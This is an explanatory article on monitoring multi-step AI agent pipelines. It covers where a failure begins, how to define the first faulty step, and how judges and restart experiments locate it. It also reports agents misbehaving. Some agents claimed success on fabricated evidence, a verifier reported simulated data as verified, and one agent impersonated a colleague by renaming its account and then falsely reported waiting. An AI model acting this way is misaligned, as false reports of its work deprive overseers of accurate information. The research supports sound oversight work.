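# Detecting the first faulty output in multi-step AI pipelines: monitoring at the cause and at the symptom

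## Pipelines, errors and the two places to monitor

In an AI pipeline, language models and software tools carry out a task in several steps, each using the output of earlier ones. Programming agents work this way, as do systems that look up documents before answering a question. If one output is wrong and later steps use it, the error can reach the end of the run before anyone notices. Operators can look for such errors at the end, once the result is visibly wrong, or along the way, as each output appears.

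One run of a coding agent shows how far apart those two places can be. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work through the command line on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that scores only the final state of the machine. In this run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder tracked by the version-control program git. At step 2, the agent issued a command to find the repository and move into it. The terminal printed nothing, and the agent assumed the command had worked, though it was still in `/app`, the directory where it had started. At step 6, it issued two git commands to set up a branch, again with no output, and after that it never reconsidered where it was. In steps 7 to 22, it wrote every page of the site in the wrong directory without getting an error message. At step 23, it tried to add the files to git, and git returned an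 error because the directory was not a git repository.

Zhao and colleagues say only that the change of directory failed silently. GNU's *dirname*, the manual page for one of the programs in that command, suggests how. The command searched for a folder named `.git`, cut the last part off its path with `dirname`, and moved to what remained. Given a string with no slash in it, `dirname` prints a single dot, which stands for the current directory. So if the search found nothing, the agent told the computer to move to where it already was, and the computer did so. This is an inference, but it fits the silence, since a move to a directory that does not exist normally produces a complaint. If it is right, every program involved worked as documented, and a monitor that looked for error codes would have found none at step 2. (Step 6 is harder to explain. Git normally refuses such commands outside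 a repository, with the message that appeared at step 23, and the published account gives no reason for the silence.)

### The parts of a pipeline

For Zhao and colleagues a *step* is one turn of the agent, with one piece of reasoning and one action. In pipelines with several models the word covers any single output or action by a model, an agent or a tool. The recorded sequence of steps in one run is the *trace*. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write it as

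x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, …, a_{T−1}, o_T, x_T

where x_t is the state of the agent and its surroundings at time t, a_t is an action and o_{t+1} is the result that the agent observes. A *prefix* is the part of the trace that exists so far. After step 6 of the website run, the prefix holds six steps, no error message and no information about step 23. Anyone who wants to catch the mistake at that moment has only those six steps to go on.

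The *harness* is the ordinary software that runs the models, calls the tools and records the trace. In the website run, it was Terminus2, which connects the model to a terminal. A harness can also cause a wrong output. Wang and colleagues scanned Who&When, a public collection of failed runs. In 25 of its 58 hand-crafted runs, they found that a content filter at the model's provider had cut off the agent in charge, and the harness had printed a final answer that no agent produced.

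A *handoff* is the point where one step's output becomes another step's input. Even a single agent has a handoff at every turn, when the harness adds the terminal's output to the text that the model reads next. This is how the empty result of step 2 became the basis for every later step. In teams of agents, both the handoffs and their failures are easier to see. Wang and colleagues read 95 failed runs in full, with a language model as annotator. In ten of them, the trouble began when a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted description of the task, and the team then worked on the wrong question.

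Many pipelines also contain a *judge*, a language model that assesses another model's output. A judge is itself a step in the pipeline and can be wrong like any other. In one run that Wang and colleagues annotated, a verifying agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

The same terms fit a retrieval-augmented workflow, in which a system fetches documents and gives them to a model together with the question. Suppose an employee asks how many days of leave she may carry into next year. One model turns her question into a search query. A retriever returns a dozen passages from the company's files, a ranking step keeps the best three, and a second model writes an answer from them. A judge then compares the answer with the passages. If the retriever returns last year's policy, the ranking step puts it first because it matches the query well.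 The second model summarises it accurately, and the judge confirms that the answer agrees with its source. Each later step works correctly on a bad input, and the employee gets a wrong number with a citation. Wang and colleagues describe how such a mistake can spread further: the false statement stays in memory, another agent reuses it, and an action based on it changes an outside system.

### Fault, error and failure

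Engineers who build dependable computers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech. The distinction is useful here because each word refers to a different moment in the run. The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues that grew out of committee work begun in 1980.

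A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure later. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. An error is *detected* once a message or signal indicates its presence, and until then it is *latent*.

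| Point in the website run | What happened | In these terms |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | The command leaves the agent in `/app`, and the agent takes the silence for success | A fault becomes active and produces an error |
| Steps 3–22 | The agent goes on to build the site in `/app` | The error is latent and spreads to new files |
| Step 23 | Git prints its message | The error is detected |
| End of the run | The task's tests do not pass | Failure |

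The error is that the agent is in one directory and acts as if it were in another. Which cause counts as the fault is more a matter of choice. It could be the command, which did not handle an empty search, the agent's tendency to treat a lack of output as success, or the harness, which let the agent proceed without confirming its location. The words "adjudged or hypothesized" allow for this choice, and investigators often choose the cause they can repair.

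Research on agents does not strictly follow this vocabulary. Wang and colleagues stay close to it, but Zhao and colleagues use "error" for a problematic step, which is an event, and "failure" for the final outcome. When they call step 2 the *decisive error*, they mean the mistake that determined the outcome. The *origin* is the earliest step at which the run departs from the right course in a way that leads to the failure. Both labels fall on step 2 in the website run, but they can fall on different steps in other runs, and the choice between them affects how well a monitor appears to perform.

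Avižienis and colleagues also observe that faults, errors and failures form a chain. When component A delivers a wrong result to component B, that is a failure of A and, from B's side, an external fault. The fault causes an error in B's state, B passes a wrong result to the next component, and the chain continues. In the leave example, the retriever fails first, and its failure is the fault that causes the answering model's error. The same event can therefore be an effect or a cause, depending on which handoff one examines.

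Many errors also never cause a failure. The incorrect part of the state may never affect the service, or a later operation may overwrite it in time. Redundancy in the system, some of it unplanned, can also compensate for an error. For example, an agent may write a broken script at step 4 and replace it at step 6 before it does any harm. This makes systems more reliable, but it also means that an alarm at step 4 may flag an error that would never have caused a failure.

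### Checking the end and checking along the way

People who run large websites have long had to choose between these two kinds of monitoring. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, distinguishes what is broken from why it is broken. What is broken is the *symptom*, such as a page that loads slowly, and why is the cause, such as an overloaded processor, which may be only an intermediate cause. The chapter also notes that, as in the chain above, the same problem can be a symptom to one engineer and a cause to another. For example, slow database reads are a symptom to the engineer who looks after the database and a cause to the one who looks after the website.

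*Monitoring at the symptom* means checking the end result, or waiting for the first visible sign of trouble, and then working back through the trace to find where the trouble started. *Monitoring at the cause* means checking outputs as the steps produce them, to catch the wrong one at or near its origin. Both methods may use the same trace, but they differ in when someone reads it and what information the reader has at that point.

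Someone who starts from the symptom has a large advantage. They know the run failed, so there is something to find, and they can search the whole trace. But this works only when somebody can see the failure. The employee with the wrong leave figure has no reason to complain until her leave days disappear. Agents can also hide a failure. Zhao and colleagues found that in 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success on fabricated evidence. Google's engineers have the same difficulty when a server reports success but returns the wrong content. Counting error codes misses this failure, so they can detect it only by testing the whole system from outside.

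Even a visible symptom may mislead. Git's message at step 23 was true, but the most literal response, creating a new repository in `/app`, would remove the message and still leave the site outside the repository that the agent had set out to find. Wang and colleagues give a more systematic example. They labelled the symptom in 44 of their failed runs "incorrect verification", and those runs had five different kinds of origin, including 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications and 6 corrupted handoffs. A language model did the annotation, and the paper reports no check of its agreement with human annotators, so the exact split is uncertain. Still, a team that knew only the label would not know whether to check the source of a claimed fact, the state of the machine or the wording of the brief.

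A late alarm is the more serious problem. In the website run, the *detection delay*, the distance from the origin to the alarm, was 21 steps, which wasted little besides computation. Wang and colleagues retell a worse case from a simulated software company, in which an agent had to get the location of a repository from a colleague named Alex Turner over the company chat. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. No error message appeared when things went wrong. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would not have restored the account, because the change was in a system outside the agent.

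A check just after the rename, or just after step 2 of the website run, could have caught the mistake while it was still small. In the website run, a single query would establish whether the current directory is inside a git repository, but somebody has to know to make that query. A successful change of directory normally returns an empty result, so the output alone doesn't show whether the step went wrong. The monitor needs a standard from outside the step, in this case that the task requires work inside a repository. For the retrieval workflow, the standard is that only the current policy counts, and the judge in the example did not have it.

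Monitoring at the cause also means judging a step without knowing the outcome. A human annotator can look at step 2 knowing what happened at step 23, but a monitor that reads the prefix has to predict whether an odd step will make the run fail or the agent will correct it later. In the data of Zhao and colleagues, 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error. A monitor that caught every error and stopped each run at the first one would have ended roughly 430 of the 610 successes, which gives an idea of how much good work a strict policy could destroy. No real monitor is that sensitive, and a monitor can respond without stopping the run. For example, asking the agent to confirm its directory takes one step.

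Google's own engineers, however, recommend spending much more effort on catching symptoms than causes, and worrying only about causes that are very definite and very imminent. This makes sense for a popular website, which answers a stream of similar requests, so a broken database soon shows up as slow or failed pages. Most requests are also easy to repeat. A pipeline run is a single long piece of work, and its symptoms may appear after the damage is done or not at all, so it seems worth putting more effort into causes than a web engineer would.

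The reasoning behind the advice is harder to dismiss. The engineers who ran Bigtable, a Google storage system, once received so many alerts that they spent much of their time sorting through them and often missed the few problems that affected users. They turned off the email alerts and temporarily relaxed the performance target that triggered the rest. A pipeline monitor that alerts people to every recoverable error could easily cause the same problem.

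## What counts as the first faulty step, and how to measure it

In the website run, step 2 was both the earliest mistake and the one that settled the outcome, so it was the obvious step for a monitor to catch. In many runs, these are different steps. An alarm at step 17 is prompt if the trouble began at step 16, but nearly useless if the agent had no real chance of succeeding after step 6. Researchers use at least four rules to choose the step from which to measure an alarm's delay, and they often fail to distinguish between them. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), for instance, uses "where the failure began" and "the decisive step" to mean the same thing.

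### Four definitions

In the formulas below, h_t is the prefix after step t, a_t is the step the agent took at t, and c is a continuation of the run. Ω is 1 for a run that succeeds and 0 for a run that fails.

The *origin* is the definition closest to everyday speech. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in programming, computer use and bioinformatics, and had annotators mark the first mistake in each. A step counts as a mistake if it commits the agent to something (merely reading a file does not), if it is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that moment, and if it leads away from any path that could still solve the task. The first mistake is then

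m = min { t : a_t is a mistake, given h_{t−1} }

Because annotators may not use hindsight, this is a natural target for a monitor that has only the prefix.

The *decisive error* rests on a what-if question. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the paper that introduced Who&When, imagine a failed run in which one mistaken action becomes a correct one. The steps before it stay as they were, and the steps after it change accordingly. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was decisive, and if several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, who train a monitor to catch this error during the run, give a formula for it in their Definition 2.1. In the notation used here it reads

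k* = min { k : Ω(h_{k−1}, ã, c) = 1 for some correct step ã and some continuation c }

where c has to be a continuation that the system could actually produce.

The *point of no return* is the moment at which failure becomes inevitable. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define it as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails:

t_pnr = min { t : Ω(h_t, c) = 0 for every feasible continuation c }

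Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replace these yes-or-no questions with a probability. The *prefix value*, written V(h_t), is the agent's chance of still solving the task from h_t onwards, using only the steps left in its budget. The step to look for is the one at which this probability falls furthest:

t_drop = the t with the largest V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

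Shen and colleagues call it the "decisive step", which invites confusion with the decisive error, so "largest drop" is the better name.

### What the formulas give when read literally

If an agent can sometimes solve a task but fails one run because of a blunder at step 40, the formula still places the decisive error at step 1. Some first step is correct, and it may be the one the agent took, since the formula doesn't require the original step to have been wrong. From there, some continuation that the system could produce avoids the blunder and succeeds. So k = 1 meets the condition, and the formula takes the minimum k. The same argument applies to every failed run of every task that the system could solve after a correct first step.

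The sentence after the formula in *AgentForesight* gives a different definition: the earliest step whose error no later continuation can recover from. To match it, the formula would need a second condition, that every continuation of the *uncorrected* prefix h_k fails. The result would be the point of no return with a repair condition added. The mismatch has little practical effect because Zhang, Zhu and colleagues never compute k* from the formula. They insert errors at known steps in successful runs, or have language models propose and vote on candidate steps in failed runs.

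The older definition from Who&When avoids this problem because it considers only steps that somebody has already judged to be mistakes, but it has another problem. In the corrected run, Zhang, Yin and colleagues have the later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", so correcting one mistake also corrects all the mistakes after it. The steps before the first mistake were already right, so correcting that mistake makes the whole run correct, and the run succeeds. On this reading, the earliest decisive error is always the first mistake, even if the agent repaired it two steps later.

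Repaired mistakes are common enough to affect which step counts as the first faulty one. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs. They found 381 errors, about 7.6 per run, but only one in each run was critical to the failure. Of the other 331, the agent later repaired 62%. Another 7% were never repaired but did no harm, as when an agent counted four search results as two and never used the number. When Qi and colleagues built their own set of labelled runs, they told annotators to set repaired mistakes aside. That is sensible, but the definition they adopt from Who&When would not exclude those mistakes by itself.

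Rerunning the agent after a correction shows what happens next, so an annotator doesn't have to imagine it. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step, reruns the steps that follow, and checks whether the failure becomes a success. If the agent behaves randomly, though, a success is weak evidence that the correction helped unless we know how often the run would have succeeded without it. An agent that solves a task in half its attempts will turn half its failures into successes if it starts again without any correction. The quantity to measure is therefore the difference in success rate between runs continued from the corrected step and runs continued from the original one.

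Randomness is also a problem for the point of no return. A language model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw, and unless the software cuts off the unlikely words, every word has some chance. So there is nearly always a possible continuation in which the agent notices its mistake and types the right commands. "Every continuation fails" is true only when a correct finish is impossible, for example because the agent has deleted the only copy of a file or has too few steps left. In the website run, even after git's message at step 23, the agent could have copied its pages into the right folder as long as it had turns left. Taken literally, then, the point of no return often comes near the end of the run, too late to be of much use to a monitor.

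(Some systems do cut off the unlikely words. The agent that Shen and colleagues studied draws only from the likeliest words that together make up 80% of the probability. Some continuations then have a probability of exactly zero, but nobody could establish by trial that all the successful ones do.)

Chen and colleagues use a more practical rule when they label runs. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent is responsible for checking facts, the run counts as recoverable until the checker misses the invention, so the label goes to the checker. In the example of the outdated leave policy, the final judge only had to compare the answer with the retrieved passages, so the label would go to an earlier step, presumably the retrieval. If the judge also had to check the date, the label would move to the judge, even if every output in the run stayed the same. This rule is reasonable for a developer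 who wants to know which component to repair, but it is awkward for scoring a monitor, because an alarm at the invented fact would count as premature.

The definition of a first mistake holds up best when read literally, although one of its conditions has to be read loosely. If a first mistake led away from *any* path that could still solve the task, no agent could recover from one, yet Rahman and colleagues report that agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs with a first mistake. The condition has to mean that the step points in the wrong direction, which leaves open how serious the mistake is, from making the run fail to doing no harm.

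People who apply these rules agree fairly well, though less on long runs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Rahman and colleagues' annotators reached 0.73 on the step of the first mistake. Chen and colleagues' annotators reached 0.64 before they discussed their answers. Qi and colleagues' annotators reached 0.91 on customer-service runs of about 29 steps and 0.67 on programming runs of about 120. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on 184 failures and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels.

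Some of this doubt comes from trying to name a single faulty step for each run. *DoVer* (2025) points to a run in Who&When that contains four separate attempts at the task. Each attempt can go wrong at a different point, so no single step can represent the errors in all of them. Rahman and colleagues likewise found no turning point in about 43% of failed runs, where the failure built up gradually.

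Agreement among annotators shows only that they read a rule in the same way. Finding out whether the step they agree on changed the agent's chance of success requires running the agent again.

### Measuring the value of a prefix

Shen and colleagues did so with a programming agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects with tests that check whether a fix works. The agent used Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model, and had at most 100 steps per attempt. It tried each of 150 tasks eight times and succeeded in 68% of the 1,200 runs. It solved 77 tasks every time and 28 never, so most tasks were too easy or too hard to be useful. The researchers kept the 21 tasks with two to six successes, because a failed run on one of these had a real chance of success at the start and lost it along the way.

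To estimate V(h_t), the agent must be put back exactly where it was after step t. Shen and colleagues start a fresh copy of the computing environment and rerun the recorded commands in order. After each command, they compare the output and the changed files with the record, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps. If anything else differs, they discard the run. They save a snapshot every five steps up to step 50, and every ten steps after that.

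They then restart the agent from a snapshot. The agent receives the recorded conversation up to that point with nothing added, the remaining step budget, and a new random seed. The project's tests score its output. The share of restarts that succeed is the estimate of V(h_t), and the estimates along the run form a curve.

The researchers run most of their restarts where the curve changes. They begin with eight per snapshot. Where two neighbouring estimates differ by 0.25 or more, they test the midpoint and keep halving the gap until they narrow the drop to a single step. They then raise the number of restarts on both sides of the largest drop to 32. They also test the steps that language-model judges have labelled, with at least 16 restarts just before and just after each. Each curve takes about 331 continuations on average.

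At the start of a run, V(h_0) is simply the agent's pass rate on the task, p(x). At the end of a failed run, V(h_T) is zero. If one adds up all the drops in between, the intermediate terms cancel:

[V(h_0) − V(h_1)] + [V(h_1) − V(h_2)] + … + [V(h_{T−1}) − V(h_T)] = V(h_0) − V(h_T) = p(x)

So each step has a share of the loss, and the shares sum to one. If the agent started with a 0.5 chance of success and one step lowered it by 0.2, that step accounts for 40% of the loss. A step that improved the agent's chances has a negative share.

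The estimates are rough, with a standard error of about 0.08 even after 32 restarts. Shen and colleagues therefore place the point of no return using an upper confidence bound, the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with the results. They look for the earliest step from which this bound stays at or below 0.15. With no success in 24 restarts, the bound is 0.10 and the step qualifies, but a single success raises it to 0.19. A finite number of restarts can support this claim, which is weaker than "every continuation fails". An agent with a true success rate of 5% would still fail 24 times in a row about 29% of the time. On hard tasks, the agent can also begin below the threshold. In two of the runs, the certified point of no return is step 0, before the agent has done anything, although the agent had solved both tasks in two of its eight original attempts.

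Shen and colleagues call a failure a *cliff* if a single drop accounts for at least half of the total fall in a smoothed version of its curve that can only fall or stay level. Otherwise it is *erosion*. In one case of erosion, the agent had succeeded in six of eight restarts at step 5, then lost that chance gradually over about twenty steps while it pursued a wrong theory about which function caused the bug. The main agent's 47 usable curves included 17 cliffs and 30 cases of erosion, and the 60 from a weaker agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, included 20 cliffs and 40 cases of erosion. This fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that many failures have no turning point, and it makes the largest drop an unreliable target too. In simulations based on the fitted curves, the full procedure found the exact step with the largest drop in only 28% of trials and came within three steps of it in 47%.

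### Where judges put the first mistake

Most collections of labelled failures rely on a person or, increasingly, a language model to read the trace. Shen and colleagues gave their failed runs to four OpenAI models and asked each for the first mistake, using the instructions of Rahman and colleagues. In one run, about a spacing bug in the plotting library matplotlib, the models' answers were far from the step where the success rate of restarts dropped. At step 5, the agent was reading the right part of the code, and 9 of 32 restarts succeeded. At step 6, it decided that the problem was in another class and searched for that instead. None of 32 restarts succeeded after that.

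| Event in the matplotlib run | Step |
|---|---|
| Largest drop, and certified point of no return | 6 |
| First mistake according to GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 | 17 |
| First mistake according to a human annotator | 20 |
| First change to the code | 23 |
| First explicit error signal | 31 |
| First mistake according to o3 | 49 |

The agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full at step 17. A reader could sensibly place the mistake there, because little in the earlier text looks wrong. A file search at step 6, for example, looks like ordinary work.

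Over the 47 runs, the four judges gave 188 answers, of which 26 were "no mistake" and 162 named a step. Only 7 answers named the step of the largest drop. Of the other 155 named steps, 67 came before the largest drop, 45 came after it but no later than the point of no return, and 43 came after the point of no return. For 66% of the labels, the restarts showed no drop at the labelled step. Results for the weaker agent were similar, with no drop at 63% of labels, and 14 of 240 answers named the step of the largest drop.

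The judges also disagree with one another. Over 57 runs, including ten successful ones that the researchers mixed in, GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer 21 times. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra agreed 52 times, but they are closely related models, so a vote that included both would count nearly the same judgment twice. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.5 and o3 all agreed on only three runs. Some of the disagreement comes from judges being inconsistent. When o3 read the same 20 runs three times, it gave the same answer all three times on only five.

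Both GPT-6 models marked a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs. Shen and colleagues treat this as over-flagging, and they are probably right, because the prompt asked for errors that contribute to a wrong outcome and a human annotator using the same rubric flagged only one of the ten. Their criticism isn't quite fair to the original rule, though, since Rahman and colleagues expect some successful runs to contain a mistake that the agent later offsets. On the failed runs, the human's labels were hardly closer to the drops in success rate than the models' labels were. Of the 23 steps the annotator marked, two fell on the largest drop, and at five of the ten that the researchers could test, the success rate did not fall.

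The 66% figure calls for some caution. With 16 restarts on each side, a true fall from 0.35 to 0.25 would appear as no fall about a third of the time. A label placed after the point of no return can also show hardly any drop, because almost nothing is left to lose by then. Such a label is at fault for being late, but it may well mark a real mistake. The labels are also not random, since those from the GPT-6 models captured 16% of a run's total loss within one step on either side, compared with 4% for a randomly chosen step.

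### What a restart gains

If the curve locates the loss, then acting on it should help. Shen and colleagues compare continuing a run with abandoning it and starting afresh. Let R(x, b) be the probability that a fresh run on task x succeeds within b steps. With a total budget of B steps, the *restart point* is the first step at which a fresh run looks better by a clear margin:

t_r = min { t : R(x, B − t) − V(h_t) ≥ 0.10 }

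Based on calculations from the recorded runs, restarting there raises the expected success rate on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the certified point of no return raises it to 0.53. Restarting at a judge's label lowers it by 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the judge.

The calculation makes the generous assumption that a policy based on the curves never restarts a run that would have succeeded. Of the 30 runs with a restart point, 13 have it at step 0, where runs that will fail are identical to runs that will succeed, so no policy could restart only the failures. A continuation from step 0 is also a fresh run, so the apparent advantage of restarting there can only be noise.

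Shen and colleagues also carried out real restarts, eight for each of the 30 runs. Of these 240 attempts, 39% succeeded, against an estimated 26% for continuing. The gain came from the 17 runs restarted at a step later than step 0, where 49% of the new attempts succeeded, against an estimated 25% for continuing. In the 13 runs restarted at step 0, the figures were 26% and 27%. The difference in the 17 runs may be somewhat too large, because a restart point tends to appear where the estimate for continuing happens to be low. Even so, it is good evidence that restarting a run that has gone wrong can help, and better evidence than the figure of 0.57.

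Restarting at the judges' labels, or always at step 10, does worse overall because both policies also discard runs that were going to succeed. On the failed runs alone, restarting at the step that either GPT-6 model labelled would have succeeded 32% of the time, slightly more than the 29% for the restart point. Restarting at step 10, with no diagnosis, would have succeeded 37% of the time because it leaves plenty of steps for the new attempt. For a restart, knowing whether a run is failing seems to matter more than knowing exactly where it began to fail.

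The curves could not serve as a live monitor, because 331 continuations take far more compute than the run they examine. The evidence is also narrow, since it covers two agents from one model family and one kind of task, and only 21 of the 150 tasks were usable for the main agent. Replay succeeded for 70 of the 94 runs the researchers tried, and most of the others failed because a command printed something different the second time. Pipelines that send messages or change outside accounts would be harder to replay, and the run in which an agent renamed itself "Alex Turner" could not be rewound this way.

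The step budget also affects the curves. The main agent ran out of steps in 31% of its continuations, so a late drop in a curve may partly reflect the step limit. The weaker agent ran out in 58%, and Shen and colleagues use its curves only to check their results about labels.

### Mistakes that the agent usually makes

A prefix value compares what the agent did with what the same agent would usually have done from that point. This can hide a serious mistake, as an invented example shows (the numbers come from none of these studies). Suppose that an agent reaches a step where it makes a certain mistake 90% of the time. If it avoids the mistake, it succeeds with probability 0.8. If it makes the mistake, it succeeds with probability 0.05. Before the step, its value is

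V = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125

After the mistake, the value falls only from 0.125 to 0.05, although a correction at that step would have raised the agent's chance of success to 0.8. If the researchers restarted the agent 16 times from just before the step and 16 times from just after it, they would expect two successes from the first set and about one from the second. Roughly one time in three, they would see no drop.

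More generally, let q be the probability of the mistake, s the chance of success without it and f the chance with it. The value before the step is (1 − q)s + qf, and after the mistake it is f, so

drop = (1 − q)(s − f)

Correcting the mistake raises the chance of success by s − f, but the curve drops by only (1 − q)(s − f) when the mistake occurs. If the agent rarely makes the mistake (q = 0.1), the drop in the example would be 0.675, which is easy to see. If the agent always makes it, the drop is zero. When such a mistake comes at the start, the agent's pass rate on the whole task is 0.125, and Shen and colleagues would class the task as "doomed", with no faulty step to locate, even though correcting that one step would usually solve it.

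The small drop is the right measure for deciding whether to restart, since a fresh run would probably repeat the mistake. A developer who wants to improve the agent needs the value of correcting the mistake, and so does a monitor that can change an output before the next step uses it. The lack of a drop therefore doesn't prove that a judge's label is wrong.

Even a habitual mistake must lower the success rate if it leaves the agent with almost no chance and the agent had a good chance just before it. If 40% of restarts succeed both before and after a labelled step, that step was not fatal for this agent, though it may still have kept the agent from doing better. To distinguish harmless steps from habitual mistakes, one could replace the labelled step with a correct one, restart the agent many times from there, and compare the success rate with that of restarts from the uncorrected prefix.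 Shen and colleagues measured only the success rate from the uncorrected prefix.

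## How early errors begin and how long they stay hidden

Checking every step is worthwhile only if errors usually begin well before they become visible. Zhao et al. and Wang et al. both measured this delay, but they studied different kinds of task and used different criteria for when an error becomes visible.

### Three moments in a failed run

Zhao and colleagues collected 3,843 complete runs on Terminal-Bench from seven models in three harnesses. They kept the 89 tasks that every combination of model and harness had completed, which left 610 successful runs and 1,184 failed ones. In each failed run, annotators marked the decisive error and two later moments. *Lock-in* is the step after which the agent never recovered. The *first observable sign* is the first outside evidence of trouble, such as an error message. In the website run, the decisive error came at step 2, lock-in at step 6 and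 the first observable sign at step 23.

The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12 and the median first sign at about step 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. Zhao and colleagues also counted how many steps the agent had in each run to repair a decisive error before lock-in. The median was one step, even though the median error and the median lock-in are about five steps apart.

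Both results can be true, as five invented runs show:

| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Steps between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 18 | 11 |
| D | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| E | 20 | 21 | 1 |
| **Median** | **7** | **12** | **1** |

A median is the middle value of a sorted list, and the runs sort differently in each column. The median error step (7) comes from run C and the median lock-in step (12) from run B, so subtracting them mixes two different runs. Means don't have this problem (13 − 8.8 = 4.2, which is also the mean of the last column), but a mean of 4.2 would hide that lock-in came at most one step after the error in three of the five runs.

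The real windows vary just as much. In 39% of the failed runs, the decisive error was also the lock-in, so only a check before the action took effect could have been in time. In 44% of runs, an alarm two steps after the error would have come before lock-in, but the share falls to 20% for an alarm ten steps after the error.

The delay before the first visible sign is also hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues put it at around ten steps, but they get this by comparing the medians of 16 and 7. The median of 16 also covers only failed runs in which a sign appeared. They report elsewhere that 72% of failed runs received an error signal. If the other 28% are counted as never showing a sign, the median across all failed runs must be later than step 16.

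Lock-in is less final than the term suggests. Zhao and colleagues report no recovery after it, but they do not claim that recovery was impossible. In the website run, for instance, the agent could still have moved its files long after lock-in at step 6. The one-step window applies to agents working without help, and a monitor that can interrupt them probably has longer.

The median of 7 is also less certain than the high agreement on the labels suggests. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then checked each draft against the full run. Their agreement on the three steps was at least 0.94, compared with the 0.73 that Rahman and colleagues report for the first mistake. Part of the gap comes from a scoring method that gives credit for near misses, but two people who correct the same draft will also tend to agree with it. When Rahman and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on terminal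 runs, it named the exact first mistake in 25% of failures and was off by 8.6 steps on average. However, that test targeted the first mistake rather than the decisive error, and human reviewers may have caught most of the bad drafts.

### Why first errors come early

Step 7 of 27 is about a quarter of the way through a run. Wang and colleagues put the median origin even earlier, at 18% of the way through. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make production decisions, also found that first errors concentrate near the start. These results might suggest that the opening steps are the most error-prone and that a monitor could concentrate on them.

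That doesn't follow. First errors come early even if every step is equally risky, because a late step can contain the first error only if all the steps before it were right. In the terminal runs of Rahman and colleagues, a step that followed a correct step was wrong 5.3% of the time. Suppose this rate held throughout a 27-step run. The chance that the first error had occurred by step k would be

1 − 0.947^k

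which is 77% at step 27 and 39% at step 9. So among the runs with an error, half would have had their first one by step 9, not much later than the median of 7 in the data of Zhao and colleagues. The comparison is rough, since a decisive error can come later than the first one and 5.3% is an average over easy and hard tasks. But it suggests that most of the earliness is arithmetic. A monitor that relaxed after step 10 would have no good reason to do so, and Rahman and colleagues found first mistakes at a wide range of positions.

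The reported position of the first error also depends on which model labels the trace. When Shen and colleagues gave the same 47 failed programming runs to several models, the median position was 0.23 of the way through the run for both GPT-6 models, 0.39 for GPT-5.5 and 0.47 for o3. A difference between 0.18 and 0.26 in two separate studies is therefore too small to mean much.

### What causes the decisive error

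Zhao and colleagues also classified what triggered each decisive error.

| Group | Trigger | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misused information (57.9%) | Acting on an unverified assumption (a "false premise") | 30.7% |
| | Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreading output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acting before any basic check | 3.7% |
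| Lack of competence (32.8%) | Missing knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| | Choosing a reasonable strategy but failing to carry it out | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | An external obstacle | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

Misused information was the largest group of errors for all 21 combinations of model and harness, with shares from 44% to 80%. In these cases the agent had, or could easily have got, the information it needed to avoid the error.

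In one example, an agent had to create a shared directory, `/srv/shared`, with particular access rules. At step 1, it tried to do so with `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, but `sudo` was not found. At step 2, the agent ran `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research` and got the same error. It wrongly concluded that it lacked permission to create the directory and, after another failed attempt elsewhere, built everything in a folder under its home directory. At the end, it checked the access rules and found them all in place, but they were on the wrong directory.

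According to Zhao and colleagues, the agent's error was to infer from a missing program that it lacked permission. The command at step 2 makes the mistake look even worse. In a command of the form `A && B`, the shell runs B only if A has succeeded. The error message was about `sudo`, which is in the second half, so the first half must have worked and `/srv/shared` must already have existed. The message therefore showed that the agent had permission, but the agent read it as a refusal.

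A monitor with enough knowledge of the shell could have caught this error from the trace alone, but in the website run it would have had to query the agent's location. Both errors count as false premises, so the 30.7% figure doesn't measure how many such errors a monitor could catch just by reading the trace.

### Evidence that the agents did not use

Wang and colleagues looked more directly for evidence in the trace. Their 95 failed runs include 88 from Who&When, where teams of agents answer questions that often require web research. For each run, a separate instance of Claude recorded the origin, the symptom and anything before the symptom that contradicted the mistaken belief or action.

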